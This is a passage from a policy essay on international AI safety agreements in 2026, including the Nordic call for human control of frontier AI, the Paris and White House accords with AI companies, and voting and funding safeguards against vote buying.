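A permanent AI treaty would have the same protection if support lapsed, but AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons do. A treaty might work better if its main duties, such as testing and human control, were permanent and a technical body could revise the details. Efforts to buy influence would then shift to that body.

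### Agreements outside the UN

On 21 September 2026 Norway and Finland led a call for human control of the most advanced AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed capability thresholds. The 22 original signatories were leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, though news reports often describe the text as a 22-country declaration. About 30 countries had signed by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

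Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the call's initial signatories. There is no report of payments for signatures, and most of the signatories are too rich to need any. Kenya and South Africa signed, although both belong to WAICO, China's new AI organisation, and Kenya has borrowed from China for a data centre. Chinese finance evidently did not stop Kenya from supporting a stricter text than Beijing was willing to sign, though Beijing may never have objected.

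Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the first day, about as many as signed the September declaration, but they included the United States, then the largest producer of the chemicals it restricted. A small group can start a global rule if it includes the main producers, and the September group does not.

Five of the same governments, those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, went further on 9 November. They and France signed a declaration in Paris with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and a public store of test results, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Aid has little influence over these six governments, but companies have more because they supply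 the models and most of the knowledge about how to test them.

The White House accord of 29 September does not include foreign governments. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page text that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formal self-regulation. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December after meeting with the administration's AI task force. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

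Foreign governments do not vote on the accord, so there are no foreign votes to buy. It also covers several of the most important companies, which no UN text does. But a company that hires its own auditor can replace one that is too strict, so audit fees could influence safety. The accord does not cover Chinese companies, and the president who sponsored it can drop it.

Britain plans to seek a wider agreement when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls it the Manchester Compact and wants it to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Japan and France, which are all missing from the September declaration described at the start. Few G20 members depend on aid, but the group works by consensus, so the United States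 or China could remove any sentence it disliked without buying votes.

The African Union is the member most vulnerable to vote buying because it has one seat, and the government chairing it that year usually speaks for all 55 of its states.

Small groups of rich countries should therefore be harder to sway with aid than the General Assembly, though no harder to sway with threats of tariffs or sanctions. Most of the world also has no say in them. The 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives have little reason to apply rules they did not help write, and China can offer them WAICO instead. A sensible compromise would let a small group develop the tests and then open the agreement to any country that wanted to join, with money to help poorer ones comply. The ozone treaty grew in roughly this way.

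### Disclosure, voting rules and pooled money

Publishing loans and grants would make suspicious timing easier to see. Eldar argues that governments suffer some reputational harm when others learn that they traded a vote, but expects this to discourage them only weakly. Suspicious timing would also be hard to interpret, because AidData's count works out at about 950 Chinese projects a year, so any six-month period around a vote would contain hundreds unrelated to it. Disclosure would help researchers most if it included when talks on each loan began. Disclosure would not reveal threats, because a successful threat leaves no payment to disclose.

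Supermajority requirements are better at blocking bad rules than at protecting good ones. The table shows how many of the panel's 117 supporters would have had to vote no to reject its members under different thresholds.

| Share of yes and no votes needed to pass | Switches needed to defeat the panel |
|---|---|
| More than half | 58 |
| Two thirds | 38 |
| Three quarters | 28 |

A high voting threshold makes a new rule cheaper to block and an existing one harder to repeal, as with the whaling ban. AI safety would gain most from a low threshold for adoption and a high one for repeal, but opponents would have no reason to agree to this.

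Secret ballots would make threats against individual diplomats and governments harder to carry out, because nobody could see who had disobeyed. In 1995 many developing countries wanted a secret ballot on the nuclear decision, while Western governments insisted on an open vote. The conference took no vote, so it never settled the question. But a secret ballot would hide a government's vote from its own citizens, who may care about AI safety, and would not protect wording agreed beforehand from pressure. It would be easiest to justify for elections to an AI body, because the Assembly already holds elections by secret ballot.

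Pooled funds work best against the use of aid as pressure, but do little against tariffs, visa bans or limits on chip exports. Large contributors can withhold money from a fund, so the ozone fund's regular budget rounds and shared control matter as much as its size.

A small fund could address Zambia's complaint that poorer countries lack the money to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. Sending two experts from each of 100 countries would cost $1 million, assuming $5,000 per expert. If the UN paid for the travel from a common fund, no donor could ask for a favour in return.
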